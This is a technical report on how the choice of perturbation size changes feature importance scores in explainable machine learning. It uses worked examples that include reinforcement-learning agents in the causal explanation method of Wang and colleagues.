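# How perturbation size affects feature importance scores, and when scores can be compared

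## What is a perturbation-based importance score, and where does the size of the perturbation enter?

A perturbation-based importance score estimates how strongly a machine-learning model depends on one of its inputs, or features. To obtain it, an analyst changes that input, runs the model again and measures how much the output changes. The inputs might be a patient's age, the humidity over a field or the pixels of a photograph, and the output might be a price, a probability or a choice of action. The procedure only requires running the model, so it works on neural networks and other systems whose calculations are too long for anyone to follow.

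The review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series* (2025) describes a perturbation-based importance score as a comparison between a model's original prediction and its prediction after a change to a single feature. This description doesn't specify the size of the change, which the analyst has to choose. A house-price model's prediction may barely change with one extra square metre of floor area but change a great deal with fifty, so the importance the analyst reports for floor area depends on which of the two they tried.

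### Raw change and rate score

Write f for the model and x = (x₁, …, x_d) for one input with d features. To score feature i, the analyst keeps every other feature at its observed value, replaces xᵢ with xᵢ + δ, and records the new output. The amount δ is the perturbation size. The simplest result to report is the raw change:

raw change = f(x₁, …, xᵢ + δ, …, x_d) − f(x)

It comes in the units of the output, for instance dollars. Dividing its absolute value by the perturbation size gives the rate score, in units of output per unit of feature:

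rate score = |raw change| / δ

The scores of all d features, listed together, form a score vector.

Some methods use the raw change in the prediction, and others divide it by the step size. Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2022), in *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions*, recommend the raw change, typically for a step of one unit, because a reader can interpret it directly as a change in the prediction. They contrast it with an older statistical measure, Gelman and Pardoe's predictive effect, which divides by the step. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning*, also divide by the step. Their method scores the features behind the actions of reinforcement-learning agents (programs that learn by trial and error). Unlike the basic procedure, it also changes the features that the perturbed feature causally influences.

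A linear model shows how the two scores differ. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) uses one that predicts the capital C that two investments, x₁ and x₂, will yield in ten years: C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂. Adding δ to x₁ changes C by 1.05·(x₁ + δ) − 1.05·x₁ = 1.05·δ, whatever the value of x₁. Dividing this change by δ gives 1.05.

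| δ | Raw change, x₁ | Raw change, x₂ | Rate score, x₁ | Rate score, x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 10 | 1.05 | 10 |
| 100 | 105 | 1,000 | 1.05 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1,050 | 10,000 | 1.05 | 10 |

The rate score equals the absolute value of the coefficient at every perturbation size, while the raw change grows in proportion to δ. Two analysts who used different sizes on this model would therefore get the same rate scores, but their raw changes would differ by the ratio of the two sizes.

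Even here the rate score depends on units. If x₁ is in thousands of dollars and x₂ stays in dollars, the coefficient of x₁ becomes 1,050 and the first investment looks like the more important one. For this reason, *NeuralSens* (Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz, 2020) recommends normalising the inputs before taking derivatives. Similarly, the order of the raw changes in the table holds only because both investments move by the same amount. If the investor holds $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, and the analyst moves each by 10%, the raw changes are $10,500 and $1,000, and the ranking reverses.

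### Where the size sits in common methods

Few methods have a parameter labelled "perturbation size", but nearly all of them contain one.

The size of the perturbation is easy to find in additive shifts. *An ML-based Approach to Predicting Software Change Dependencies* (2025) sets every feature to its median, raises one feature by its standard deviation and records the relative change in the predicted probability, so the size differs from feature to feature. The R package *fmeffects* (2023) lets the analyst choose the step, and analysts will often want an intuitive one. The Morris method, a screening technique from engineering, divides each feature's range into p levels and moves the feature by a fixed multiple of 1/(p − 1) of that range, as *A Review of Global Sensitivity Analysis Methods* (2024) explains. With five levels, even the smallest step is a quarter of the range. The method then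 divides the change in output by the step, so its "elementary effect" is a rate score before one takes the absolute value.

When a perturbation is a percentage change, its size depends on the feature's observed value. The mean impact value method multiplies a feature by 1 + α and by 1 − α, in the notation of *The Identification of ECG Signals Using Wavelet Transform and WOA-PNN*, and compares the two outputs. *Development of an interpretable model for foot soft tissue stiffness* sets α at 10%, so a value of 200 becomes 180 and 220, a value of 2 becomes 1.8 and 2.2, and a value of zero doesn't change. The foot study then expresses each score as a share of the total, and readers can't tell from the shares alone that the 10% was a choice.

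For images, the analyst often slides a grey patch across the picture and records how much the probability of the correct class falls. The size of the perturbation is the area of the patch and how much the grey differs from what it covers. Ancona and colleagues show maps of one image made with patches of several sizes, and only the larger patches produce a map concentrated on the main subject. Blurring replaces the grey patch with a smoothed copy of the region, and the width of the blur is the size of the perturbation. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) points out that a blur leaves large, smooth objects such as mountains largely in place, so a blur wide enough to erase a small object may barely change a large one.

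When the perturbation is random noise, its size is the spread of the noise. *Cascaded neural networks improving fish species prediction accuracy* adds white noise between −0.3 and 0.3 to one input at a time; if the noise is uniform, its standard deviation is about 0.17. In *Fast Calibrated Explanations* (2024), the software perturbs a calibration dataset once, at startup, and not when a user requests an explanation, so the user may never learn how wide the noise was. *The role of artificial intelligence in developing a banking risk index* repeats the calculation at several noise levels and identifies the range of those levels as one of two crucial issues for the method.

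Other methods treat a feature as absent by replacing it with a baseline, such as zero, an average or a grey pixel. Covert and colleagues count 26 methods that simulate removing features. The size of the perturbation is then the distance between the observed value and the baseline, which is not set directly and varies with the input. Under a zero baseline, a feature that is already zero gets a raw change of zero, however heavily the model depends on it. When the replacement comes from other rows of the dataset, as in permutation importance, the feature's spread in the data plays the role of δ.

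An exact gradient has no perturbation size, because the derivative of f with respect to xᵢ is the limit of the raw change divided by δ as δ goes to zero. But approximating the derivative numerically requires a small finite step, and methods such as SmoothGrad and LIME sample a neighbourhood around the input, whose width acts as the perturbation size.

Surveys usually put gradient methods and perturbation methods in separate categories. A result by Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, suggests that the separation is partly one of size. They measure the "infidelity" of a set of scores as the expected squared gap between the output change that the scores predict for a perturbation and the change that actually occurs. If the perturbation lowers feature i alone by ε, the score with the least infidelity is

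(f(x) − f(x₁, …, xᵢ − ε, …, x_d)) / ε

As ε shrinks to zero, this criterion becomes the gradient. If ε equals xᵢ, so that the feature drops to zero, multiplying the criterion by xᵢ gives the occlusion score, which is the raw change from deleting the feature. These two well-known methods use the same criterion and differ in how far they move the feature.

### One input or a dataset, output or error

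All the formulas so far give local scores, which explain the model's prediction for a single input x, such as one patient's diagnosis. A global score describes the model's behaviour over a whole dataset, and analysts often compute it by averaging local scores. The result depends on the type of average. If the signed slope for a feature is +2 at half the data points and −2 at the other half, the plain mean is 0 but the root mean square is 2. *Metric Tools for Sensitivity Analysis with Applications to Neural Networks* (Pizarroso, Alfaya and colleagues, 2023) also warns that a feature that matters greatly in one small region can have a low average. Averaging over inputs does not remove δ, because every term in the average contains it.

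This report uses "local" and "global" in their more common sense, where a local score concerns one input and a global score concerns many. Ancona and colleagues, and Yeh and colleagues after them, use the words differently. They call a score "local" if it describes the response to very small changes around the input and "global" if it describes the total effect of moving from a baseline, so both kinds can concern a single input.

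The scores above measure how much a perturbation changes the model's output, but many global methods measure how much it changes the model's prediction error. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) reserves the word "importance" for scores based on error and calls those based on output feature effects. Its general formula for importance is the expected loss with the perturbed feature minus the expected loss with the original one. A perturbation can change the output without changing the size of the error. Suppose a model predicts $310,000 for a house that sold for $300,000. If a perturbation moves the prediction to $290,000, the output has changed by $20,000, but the prediction is still off by $10,000.

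Error-based scores depend on perturbation size differently from output-based scores. Adding independent noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ to a feature with coefficient β in a linear model raises the expected squared error by β²σ², so doubling σ quadruples the score. Dividing the score by σ leaves β²σ, which still depends on the size, so the result in the table above holds for output-based scores but not for squared error.

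### Size dependence and explanation stability

The literature uses "perturbation" and "sensitivity" for two different problems. Let S_δ(x) be the score vector a method produces for input x with perturbation size δ. The first problem, size dependence, is the subject here. It is about how scores for the same input differ between two perturbation sizes, S_δ(x) and S_δ′(x). The second, explanation stability, is about how scores differ between two nearly identical inputs under the same settings, S_δ(x) and S_δ(x′).

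Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, made the stability problem widely known. They searched for changes to photographs that people could not see and that kept the predicted class the same, but altered the saliency map, which shows which pixels matter, as much as possible. The maps shifted dramatically, often towards parts of the image that no human observer would pick out. Tolay (2026), in *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, ran a milder test on systems that detect attacks on networks of connected devices. Tolay changed the traffic data slightly, kept only the cases in which the predicted class stayed the same and the model's confidence in an attack moved by at most 0.05, and compared the explanations before and after. The explanations for a random forest were the most stable overall, while the top features in those for the XGBoost model changed more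 often. Both studies changed the input before running the explanation method.

Yeh and colleagues explicitly distinguish "significant" perturbations, which define what an explanation should capture, from "insignificant" ones, which test whether the explanation is stable. They also note that an explanation that returns the same constant for every input is perfectly stable but uninformative.

A score can be stable across inputs and still depend on the perturbation size δ, and the reverse is also possible. The raw changes of the investment model are the same at every input, but they double when δ doubles. For the model f = x₁·x₂, the rate score of x₁ is |x₂| for every δ, but a small disturbance of x₂ from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles the score.

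### The claim to be tested

*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) treats each way of perturbing a feature as defining a separate index with its own meaning. Wang and colleagues make a similar point about perturbation size alone. They found in a worked example that their rate score can vary with δ, and concluded that it is "not meaningful to compare importance vectors calculated with different δ". They describe this as a common issue of perturbation-based algorithms. Two of the models above are exceptions, since the rate scores of the investment model and of x₁·x₂ are the same at every size. The claim to test is therefore that score vectors computed with different perturbation sizes cannot be meaningfully compared unless the model has some special property.

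## Why does the score change when the size changes?

Dividing the raw change by the perturbation size would remove the effect of the size if the output always changed in proportion to it. For most models it doesn't, and a Taylor series, which writes a smooth function as a sum of powers of δ, gives the part that remains. Hold every feature but one fixed, so that f depends on x alone. Then

f(x + δ) = f(x) + δf′(x) + δ²f″(x)/2 + δ³f‴(x)/6 + …

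Here f′ is the slope of f at x, and f″, the curvature, is the rate at which that slope changes. Subtracting f(x) and dividing by δ gives the forward slope, whose absolute value is the rate score:

D+ = f′(x) + δf″(x)/2 + δ²f‴(x)/6 + …

Only the first term does not depend on δ. The curvature term contained δ² before the division, so one factor of δ remains. The curvature term has the opposite sign in the backward slope D−, so averaging the two slopes cancels it but leaves the term in δ². Wang and colleagues give an example where the series is short. If a feature s enters an agent's action as c·s², the forward slope is c(2s + δ).

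D+ is also the average of f′ from x to x + δ, if f has no jumps. With a larger perturbation, the average covers a longer stretch, so the score changes whenever the average slope on the added part differs from the average so far.

### The straight-line condition

Suppose D+ has the same value c for every positive δ up to some limit Δ. Multiplying by δ gives f(x + δ) = f(x) + cδ, so f is a straight line over that range. Conversely, if f is a straight line with slope c, then D+ = c at every size. Dividing by δ therefore removes the size dependence only where f is a straight line along that feature. For a continuous f, this also holds for the rate score, which uses the absolute value of D+, because D+ cannot change sign without passing through zero.

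The claim about comparing score vectors requires the function to be linear in each feature when the others are held fixed. The function x₁·x₂ meets this condition, although it is not a linear model. The slope must also be the same at every size in the interval. If two sizes give the same slope, the unperturbed point and the two perturbed points lie on one line, but the function can take any values between them.

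Scholbeck and colleagues propose a measure of how close a model is to a straight line along a step. They draw the line between the two ends of the step, add up the squared gaps between the model and that line, and divide by the squared gaps between the model and its own average along the step. The measure is one minus this ratio, so it equals 1 if the model is perfectly straight along the step and is lower if it bends. For the function 5x², the measure is about 0.999 for a step of 0.1 from x = 1. For a step from x = 0, it is 0.625 whatever the step's length, so shortening the step does not make the model any closer to straight by this measure.

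Many neural networks do consist of straight pieces. Their units, called ReLUs, output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) describes how such a network divides the input space into regions and behaves as a linear model inside each one. These regions are small. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) proves that the average distance from an input to the nearest boundary is at least a constant divided by the number of neurons, and its experiments found distances of about that order throughout training. With 10,000 neurons, the straight stretch around an input may be only about a ten-thousandth of a unit long. However, the nearest boundary may not lie in the feature's direction, and crossing it may barely change the slope, so the condition can fail well before the score changes noticeably.

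The condition only ensures that the rate score does not change with size. LIME fits a simple linear model to outputs sampled around the input, and its scores can depend on its settings even when f is linear. Amoukou and Brunel cite a proof by Garreau and von Luxburg that the coefficient of an important feature can become zero when the analyst changes one of LIME's parameters.

### A model whose ranking reverses

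Suppose the model is f = 2x₁ + 5x₂² and the input is (1, 0). Adding δ to x₁ raises the output by 2δ, so its rate score is 2. Adding δ to x₂ raises the output by 5δ², so its rate score is 5δ. At this input, the slope along x₂ is zero and the curvature is 10, so x₂'s entire score comes from the curvature.

| δ | Raw change, x₁ | Raw change, x₂ | Rate score, x₁ | Rate score, x₂ | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
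| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 2 | 0.5 | x₁ |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2 | 2 | tie |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 5 | x₂ |

The ranking reverses at δ = 0.4. If one analyst probes this model at δ = 0.1 and another at δ = 1, they will report scores of 0.5 and 5 for x₂. If neither publishes the perturbation size, a reader could easily conclude that they examined two different models, one of which relies on x₂ ten times as heavily as the other.

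Comparing scores computed at different perturbation sizes can also make two different models look the same. The model g = 2x₁ + 50x₂² has the score vector (2, 5) at δ = 0.1, and f has the same vector at δ = 1.

Rescaling the scores can't undo the reversal in ranking. Multiplying (2, 0.5) by any positive number leaves x₁ with the higher score, but x₂ has the higher score in (2, 5). Normalising both vectors fails for the same reason, since it divides all the scores in a vector by the same number. Multiplying x₁'s score by 1 and x₂'s by 10 would work, but the analyst can only find those factors by computing the scores at both sizes, which makes the conversion unnecessary.

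Scores can also change a lot without changing the ranking. Between δ = 0.5 and δ = 1, the score of x₂ doubles from 2.5 to 5, and x₂ stays ahead throughout. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reports the same pattern, although the cause there was grouping numerical features into bins. Scores from KernelSHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the features, moved by up to 59 times the method's sampling noise, yet the median rank correlation never fell below 0.979 and the top three features stayed the same. An analyst who compares two perturbation sizes only by rank correlation could miss such a change.

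### What "cannot be compared" means

In this report, two scores are not comparable if the difference in perturbation size could by itself explain the difference between them, or hide a real one. The reader then can't attribute the difference in scores to the models, the inputs or the features, though each score may still be correct for its own perturbation size.

Scores computed with the same size, in the same units, remain comparable. At δ = 0.1, f scores 0.5 for x₂ and g scores 5, so g responds ten times as strongly to a step of 0.1 in x₂, but this may not hold for other step sizes. Rate scores computed with different sizes are comparable if the model is linear in the feature from the observed value to the end of the larger step. The two analysts of f can therefore compare their scores for x₁ but not those for x₂. To compare rankings, they need both features to meet this condition.

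If the line isn't quite straight, you can still roughly compare scores at different sizes when you know a limit on the curvature. If the curvature never exceeds M in absolute value over the span, the forward slopes at sizes δ and δ′ differ by at most M·|δ − δ′|/2. For x₂ in the example, M is 10, so the bound is 10 × 0.9/2 = 4.5, exactly the gap between 0.5 and 5. If M were 0.1, the two scores would differ by at most 0.045.

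For a black-box model the analyst usually doesn't know M, and without a limit of this kind, a score at one size reveals little about scores at other sizes. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, prove a related result for gradients. They call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity, by a standard statistical measure, of the set of models that could have produced the prediction. The gradient is informative if the analyst knows only that the model is linear, because the gradient and the prediction together determine the whole model. If the analyst knows only that the model is differentiable and its output bounded, the gradient is not informative, and gives no information about the model's behaviour even very close to the input. It is informative again if the analyst also knows that the model's slopes and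 curvature are low.

### Curvature, saturation, jumps and oscillation

How the score responds to δ depends on the shape of the model along the feature.

For a function with simple curvature, the score rises with δ when slope and curvature have the same sign. For example, the rate score of 5x² at x = 1 is 10 + 5δ. When the signs differ, the score falls at first. The function 3x − x² has a rate score of |3 − δ| at x = 0, so a step of 3 gives the feature an importance of zero, even though every other nonzero step changes the output. Perturbing with random noise has a similar effect. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* (2018) approximates this average by the ordinary gradient plus higher derivatives weighted by the spread of the noise.

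A feature that matters can score zero under every small perturbation when the model's output is saturated. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) illustrates this with a small network whose output rises with i₁ + i₂ until the sum reaches 1 and then stays flat. At the input (1, 1), lowering either feature to 0 still leaves a sum of 1, so the output doesn't change. Both features therefore score zero at every perturbation size up to 1, though lowering both to 0 together takes the output from 1 to 0. At (1, 0.5), the score for i₁ depends on the perturbation size, because lowering i₁ by 0.5 doesn't change the output but lowering it by 1 reduces the output by 0.5.

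The zeros at (1, 1) also show that agreement between sizes is weak evidence that the scores are right. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) warns that explanations in high agreement can still all be wrong. Here, an analyst who tried δ = 0.1 and δ = 1 would get zero for both inputs each time and might conclude that neither matters. Shrikumar and colleagues avoid these zeros by measuring the change from a reference input in which both features are 0. Their method, DeepLIFT, then credits each feature with half of the output.

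A decision tree's output jumps at its thresholds, called splits, and is constant between them. Jumps also occur in any model that outputs a choice between a few classes or actions. The Taylor series does not indicate a nearby jump, because the slope is zero on both sides of it. In an example from Scholbeck and colleagues, a tree fitted to a curved relationship has a derivative of zero at x = −2.5, but a step of 1 from there crosses a split and changes the prediction.

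If the model's output changes only by a jump of height J at distance t from the observed value, the rate score is zero for δ below t and |J|/δ above it. The score rises when the perturbation first reaches the jump, then falls as δ grows because the same raw change is divided by a larger number. Suppose feature A has a jump of 1 at distance 0.2 and feature B has a jump of 3 at distance 0.5. At δ = 0.1 both score zero. At δ = 0.3 A scores 3.3 and B scores 0, but at δ = 0.6 A scores 1.7 and B scores 5, so their ranking reverses.

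When the output oscillates, the score can rise and fall repeatedly as the step size grows. In one simulation, Scholbeck and colleagues use a function that equals x below zero and 5·sin(2x) from zero upwards. At x = −3, any step up to 2 raises the output by the size of the step, so the rate score stays at 1. At x = 1, the rate score is about 5.0 for δ = 0.1, 8.3 for δ = 1 and 3.0 for δ = 2, and it is exactly zero for δ = π, a full period of the wave.

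Very small oscillations in a function affect the score most when the perturbation is also very small. The function 2x + 0.01·sin(1000x) never strays more than 0.01 from a straight line, but its slope at zero is 12, while its rate score at δ = 1 is about 2.01. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar effect in an image classifier. They gradually changed a photograph into a noisy copy that people could not tell apart from the original, and tracked the derivatives of the class score with respect to the red, green and blue values of one pixel. The derivatives fluctuated strongly, although the model classified every image on the path correctly. The example covers only one pixel, and the paper offers it as a conjecture that such fluctuations explain noisy saliency maps.

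### Why the dependence differs from input to input

When features interact, the effect of the perturbation size δ on one feature's score can depend on the values of the others, so a correction measured at one input may be wrong at another. In the model f = x₁ + x₁²·x₂, the score of x₁, measured as the forward slope at x₁ = 0, is 1 + δx₂. If x₂ is 0, the score is 1 at every size. If x₂ is 10, the score is 2 at δ = 0.1 and 11 at δ = 1. Converting a score from δ = 0.1 to δ = 1 therefore means multiplying by 1 for the first input and by 5.5 for the second, even though x₁ has the same value in both.

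A feature can also switch the model from one rule to another. Amoukou and Brunel analyse a model that equals a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ when x₆ is negative and a₃x₃ + a₄x₄ when x₆ is positive. Perturbing x₆ changes the output only if it moves x₆ across zero, so the perturbation size needed depends on how far x₆ is from zero. The size of the resulting change depends on the other four features, so x₆ can have very different scores for two inputs even when its value is the same in both.

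### Is only one size correct?

Someone might object that the scores disagree because only one size gives the correct score. The obvious candidate is the limit as the size approaches zero, which gives the derivative. Razavi and Gupta lend this some support in *What do we mean by sensitivity analysis?*, where they note that sensitivity has a clear definition around a particular point, based on partial derivatives, but no unique definition across the whole input space. Wang and colleagues also advise making δ as small as is computationally feasible. On this view, the importance of x₂ in the worked example is zero, and both analysts made an approximation error.

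However, the derivative is a poor general standard. In a decision tree, it is zero at almost every input, even for the features that decide the prediction. Wang and colleagues themselves warn that a perturbation that is too small may not change an agent's action, so a feature the agent uses would score zero. People also usually read a derivative as the effect of a one-unit increase. Scholbeck and colleagues plot a curve where the error from reading it this way is almost as large as the actual change in the prediction. In the worked example, the derivative along x₂ is zero, but a one-unit increase raises the output by 5.

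The score at each size answers a different "what if" question. The score at δ = 0.1 describes what happens if x₂ rises by a tenth of a unit, and the score at δ = 1 describes what happens if it rises by a whole unit. Both are correct. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) argue in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* that an explanation is a statistic of a function, much as a mean is a statistic of a dataset, and that it is useful only if its link to a specific question is clear. They reason that methods for scoring features can't all be formalising the same concept of importance, because their results are very different. The same argument applies to one method used at two sizes. Its two scores can differ without either being wrong, just as the mean and median of a list of incomes can.

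*Insights into sensitivity analysis of Earth and environmental systems models* (2017) similarly treats a "perturbation scale" as inherent in every method of sensitivity analysis. It describes derivative-based methods as focusing on small scales and variance-based methods as focusing on large ones.

The objection is partly right, because the question being asked determines the size. If a doctor wants to know how a patient's predicted risk would change with one more kilogram of body weight, the right step is one kilogram, and a score at any other size measures something else. Also, a model can't give a meaningful score at every size. Scholbeck and colleagues trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, on values of x between −5 and 5. Steps of 1 from any point above 4 ended outside that range, and the resulting scores were too irregular to interpret.

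## What happened when the size was varied for reinforcement-learning agents?

Many reinforcement-learning agents choose between only a few actions, such as braking and accelerating. Their output therefore jumps from one action to another, and their scores can depend heavily on the perturbation size. Wang and colleagues examined this in a small example with known equations and three simulations: a car that has to stop in time, the card game Blackjack, and a rocket landing on a pad. They also applied their method to an irrigation system, but did not vary the size there.

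### How the method scores an action

At each step, an agent observes a state, which is a list of features such as position and speed. Its policy is the rule that determines which action it takes in each state. Wang and colleagues use a rate score with the action as the output:

score = |A(sᵢ + δ) − a| / δ

Here a is the action the agent took, and A(sᵢ + δ) is the action it would have taken if feature i had been larger by δ and the features it influences had changed as a result. In the irrigation system, for instance, humidity affects the crop's weight, and the policy responds to both.

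The method calculates these knock-on changes with a structural causal model, a set of equations that each give one variable as a function of its direct causes plus a term for everything unobserved. The analyst specifies which variables affect which, and a learning algorithm fits the equations to records of the agent's behaviour. For a particular decision, the unobserved terms are the gaps between the observed and predicted values. The method keeps these terms fixed, moves feature i by δ and recalculates everything that depends on it, including the action.

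The paper compares this with a saliency version, which uses the same formula but holds all the other features at their observed values. The two versions usually give the same score to a feature that influences no other features.

### An example with known equations

Wang and colleagues define a single decision with three state features, S₁, S₂ and S₃. With their constants, the equations that matter here are:

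S₂ = 2S₁ + U₂

A = S₁ − 2S₂² + 3S₃ + Uₐ

U₂ and Uₐ are the unobserved terms. In the state they examine, S₁ is 0.50 and S₂ is 0.86, so U₂ must be −0.14. Raising S₁ by δ raises S₂ by 2δ, and the action changes by

δ − 2[(0.86 + 2δ)² − 0.86²] = −5.88δ − 8δ²

Dividing by δ and taking the absolute value gives a score of 5.88 + 8δ. The saliency version holds S₂ at 0.86, so only the first term of the action changes and the score is 1 at every size. (The authors print the action itself as 3.83, but their equations give about −3.83. The scores are unaffected, because they depend only on the change.)

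| δ | S₁, causal | S₁, saliency | S₂, both versions | S₃, both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5.96 | 1 | 3.46 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 6.68 | 1 | 3.64 | 3 |
| 1 | 13.88 | 1 | 5.44 | 3 |

The size dependence comes from the square in the policy, not from the causal model. The score of S₂ is 3.44 + 2δ in both the saliency and causal versions. The saliency score of S₁ is constant, but its causal score varies with size because of its causal link to S₂. If the policy contained −2S₂ instead of −2S₂², the causal score of S₁ would be 3 at every size.

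The link between S₁ and S₂ also makes the scores depend more on perturbation size. A step of δ in S₁ moves S₂ by 2δ, and squaring 2δ instead of δ makes the δ term four times as large for S₁ as for S₂. Causal scores can therefore depend on perturbation size even for features that enter the policy linearly, if those features influence others that enter it nonlinearly.

Here the ranking depends on the version but not on the perturbation size δ. The causal version always ranks S₁ first, while the saliency version always ranks it last.

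### A car that can only accelerate or brake

In the collision-avoidance problem, a car starts from rest and has to reach an endpoint as fast as possible and stop there. The state contains its speed V, its distance from the start X and its distance to the end D. The best policy accelerates as hard as possible until D falls to a critical value, then brakes as hard as possible. (The authors' formula has the two cases the wrong way round, but their description is correct.)

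Wang and colleagues found that, at the perturbation size used for their main result, the scores of X and D peaked at 0.502 between time steps 303 and 322, when the car switched to braking. The score of V was zero throughout. The saliency version would give X a score of zero at every step, because the policy depends only on D. In the causal version, moving the car further from the start also brings it closer to the end, so X gets the same score as D.

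Increasing δ gave more time steps a non-zero score but lowered the peak. Both effects follow from the rule for a single jump. If J is the difference between full acceleration and full braking, and d is the car's distance from the switching point, the score is J/δ when d is at most δ and zero otherwise. A larger δ widens the stretch of road with a non-zero score and lowers the score on that stretch.

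Suppose J is 2 and the car moves 0.01 closer to the switching point at each time step. Counting only the steps before the switch gives:

| δ | Non-zero score | Time steps with that score | Sum over those steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 40 | 5 | 200 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 10 | 200 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 20 | 200 |

At constant speed, the sum doesn't depend on δ, because the height of the curve falls as fast as its width grows. The score at a given moment can still change. Eight time steps before the switch, the three sizes give scores of 0, 20 and 10, so an analyst using the smallest size would conclude that the car's position didn't matter then.

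The paper's simulations average the scores for +δ and −δ, which halves the height to J/(2δ) and adds a matching stretch after the switch. The paper also suggests dividing all the scores by the highest one, which makes the peaks the same height but leaves their widths different.

The paper is unclear about which size produced the main results. In one appendix, the authors give δ as 0.1 for both the car and the irrigation system, as a share of the range or after normalisation. In another, they write that their experiments used 0.01 of the range for continuous features. Wang and colleagues' 2023 journal version contains the same discrepancy. For the car, making δ ten times smaller makes the peak ten times larger, so a researcher who repeated the experiment with 0.01 instead of 0.1 would get about 5.02 instead of 0.502.

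For the irrigation system the discrepancy hardly matters. Its policy sets the amount of water to

(radiation² − 0.4·humidity)·(1.6·crop weight + 0.2)/0.6

In the analysed state, humidity is 0.12, crop weight is 0.44 and radiation is 0.70. When one feature is raised and the others stay fixed, humidity scores 0.60 and crop weight 1.18 at every perturbation size, because the policy is linear in each. Radiation scores 2.12 at δ = 0.01 and 2.26 at δ = 0.1, a difference of about 6%. Uncertainty about δ therefore barely affects this experiment's scores, although the same uncertainty makes the other experiment's scores ambiguous by a factor of ten.

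### Blackjack and Lunar Lander

In Blackjack, the agent draws cards or sticks, trying to get as close as possible to 21 without going over. The state consists of the agent's total, the dealer's visible card and whether the agent has an ace that can count as 11. The smallest legal change to the total is one point, and its range is at most 21, so even the smallest perturbation covers about 5% of the range. An analyst who wants a perturbation between 1% and 10% of the range can only choose one or two points.

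The perturbation can't be smaller than one point, so the test can't show whether the scores settle down at smaller sizes. The increases are also large, since going from one point to two doubles the perturbation. Larger perturbations soon produce totals that fall outside the game. For example, adding two points to a total of 20 gives 22, and a player with 22 has already lost and has no decision to make.

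Wang and colleagues report that δ affected the results much more in Blackjack, but that the curves of importance over a game kept a similar general shape. They take this as a sign that the method is robust. They left the ace out of the comparison because a yes-or-no feature can only be flipped.

Lunar Lander is a more complex simulation, in which the agent controls a rocket by firing one of three engines or none. The state has eight features: two coordinates, two speeds, the angle, the speed of rotation and whether each leg is touching the ground. The paper divides a landing into three phases, based on the scores at the standard perturbation size. The angle, the speed of rotation and the horizontal speed matter most during the initial fall. Vertical speed becomes more important as the rocket nears the ground, and horizontal position and speed have high scores at touchdown.

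When δ was changed, the curves kept the same general trend, though their values and exact shapes varied slightly. This agreement may come partly from the causal model, whose equations were fitted by linear regression. Linear links between features can enlarge or shrink a perturbation, but they add no curvature. A causal model with nonlinear links could make the scores depend more on perturbation size, even for the same agent.

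In both simulations, changing δ affected the timing of the high and low scores less than their values. An analyst who wants to know when a feature mattered most during a landing may get similar answers from several sizes. This isn't guaranteed, because in the car simulation the size also determined how long a feature appeared to matter.

### Two meanings of a zero score

A feature scores zero if the policy ignores it, but a feature that matters also scores zero if the perturbation is too small to change the action. In the Blackjack game, the player's total is crucial to the decision, yet it scored zero at most steps because adding one point rarely changed that decision.

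Suppose an agent draws on totals up to 16 and sticks on 17 or more, with drawing counted as 0 and sticking as 1. At a total of 14, adding one or two points doesn't change the action, so the score is 0, but adding three gives a score of 1/3. An agent that ignored the total would score 0 for all three steps, so someone who saw only the result for one point couldn't tell the two agents apart.

To separate these cases, Wang and colleagues propose a second score based on Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a given state is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then follows its policy, with later rewards usually counting for less. The second score replaces the change in the action with the change in the Q-value:

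Q-value score = |Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)| / δ

Here s′ is the state after the perturbation and a′ is the action the agent would take in it. Adding one point to the player's total can change the chances of winning even if the agent still draws, so the total can have a non-zero Q-value score when its action score is zero. The paper describes the Q-value scores as more reasonable for Blackjack.

But a feature can affect the reward without affecting the decision. Pests reduce a crop's yield, for example, but may not affect how much water the agent gives it. In the paper's example, the agent makes a single decision with reward 100·S₂ + a·S₁, where the action a lies between −1 and 1. The best policy is to choose −1 if S₁ is negative and 1 otherwise, so S₂ doesn't affect the choice. Yet the Q-value score of S₂ is 100, while that of S₁ is at most 1. The paper therefore recommends the action score by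 default and the Q-value score as a supplement.

They also write that the action score correctly identifies S₁ as the more important feature in this example, which is true only if the perturbation is large enough. At S₁ = 0.5, a step of 0.1 in either direction leaves the action at 1, so both features score zero. Lowering S₁ by 0.6 changes the action from 1 to −1 and gives S₁ a score of 2/0.6, or about 3.3. With the 0.1 step, the action score doesn't distinguish the feature that determines the action from the irrelevant one, and the Q-value score ranks them in the wrong order.

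A zero on both scores is better evidence that a feature is irrelevant than a zero on the action score alone. A zero action score with a high Q-value score remains ambiguous. In this example, comparing the two extreme actions would resolve the ambiguity, because the Q-value of choosing 1 exceeds that of choosing −1 by 2·S₁, and S₂ cancels out.

### How far the results go

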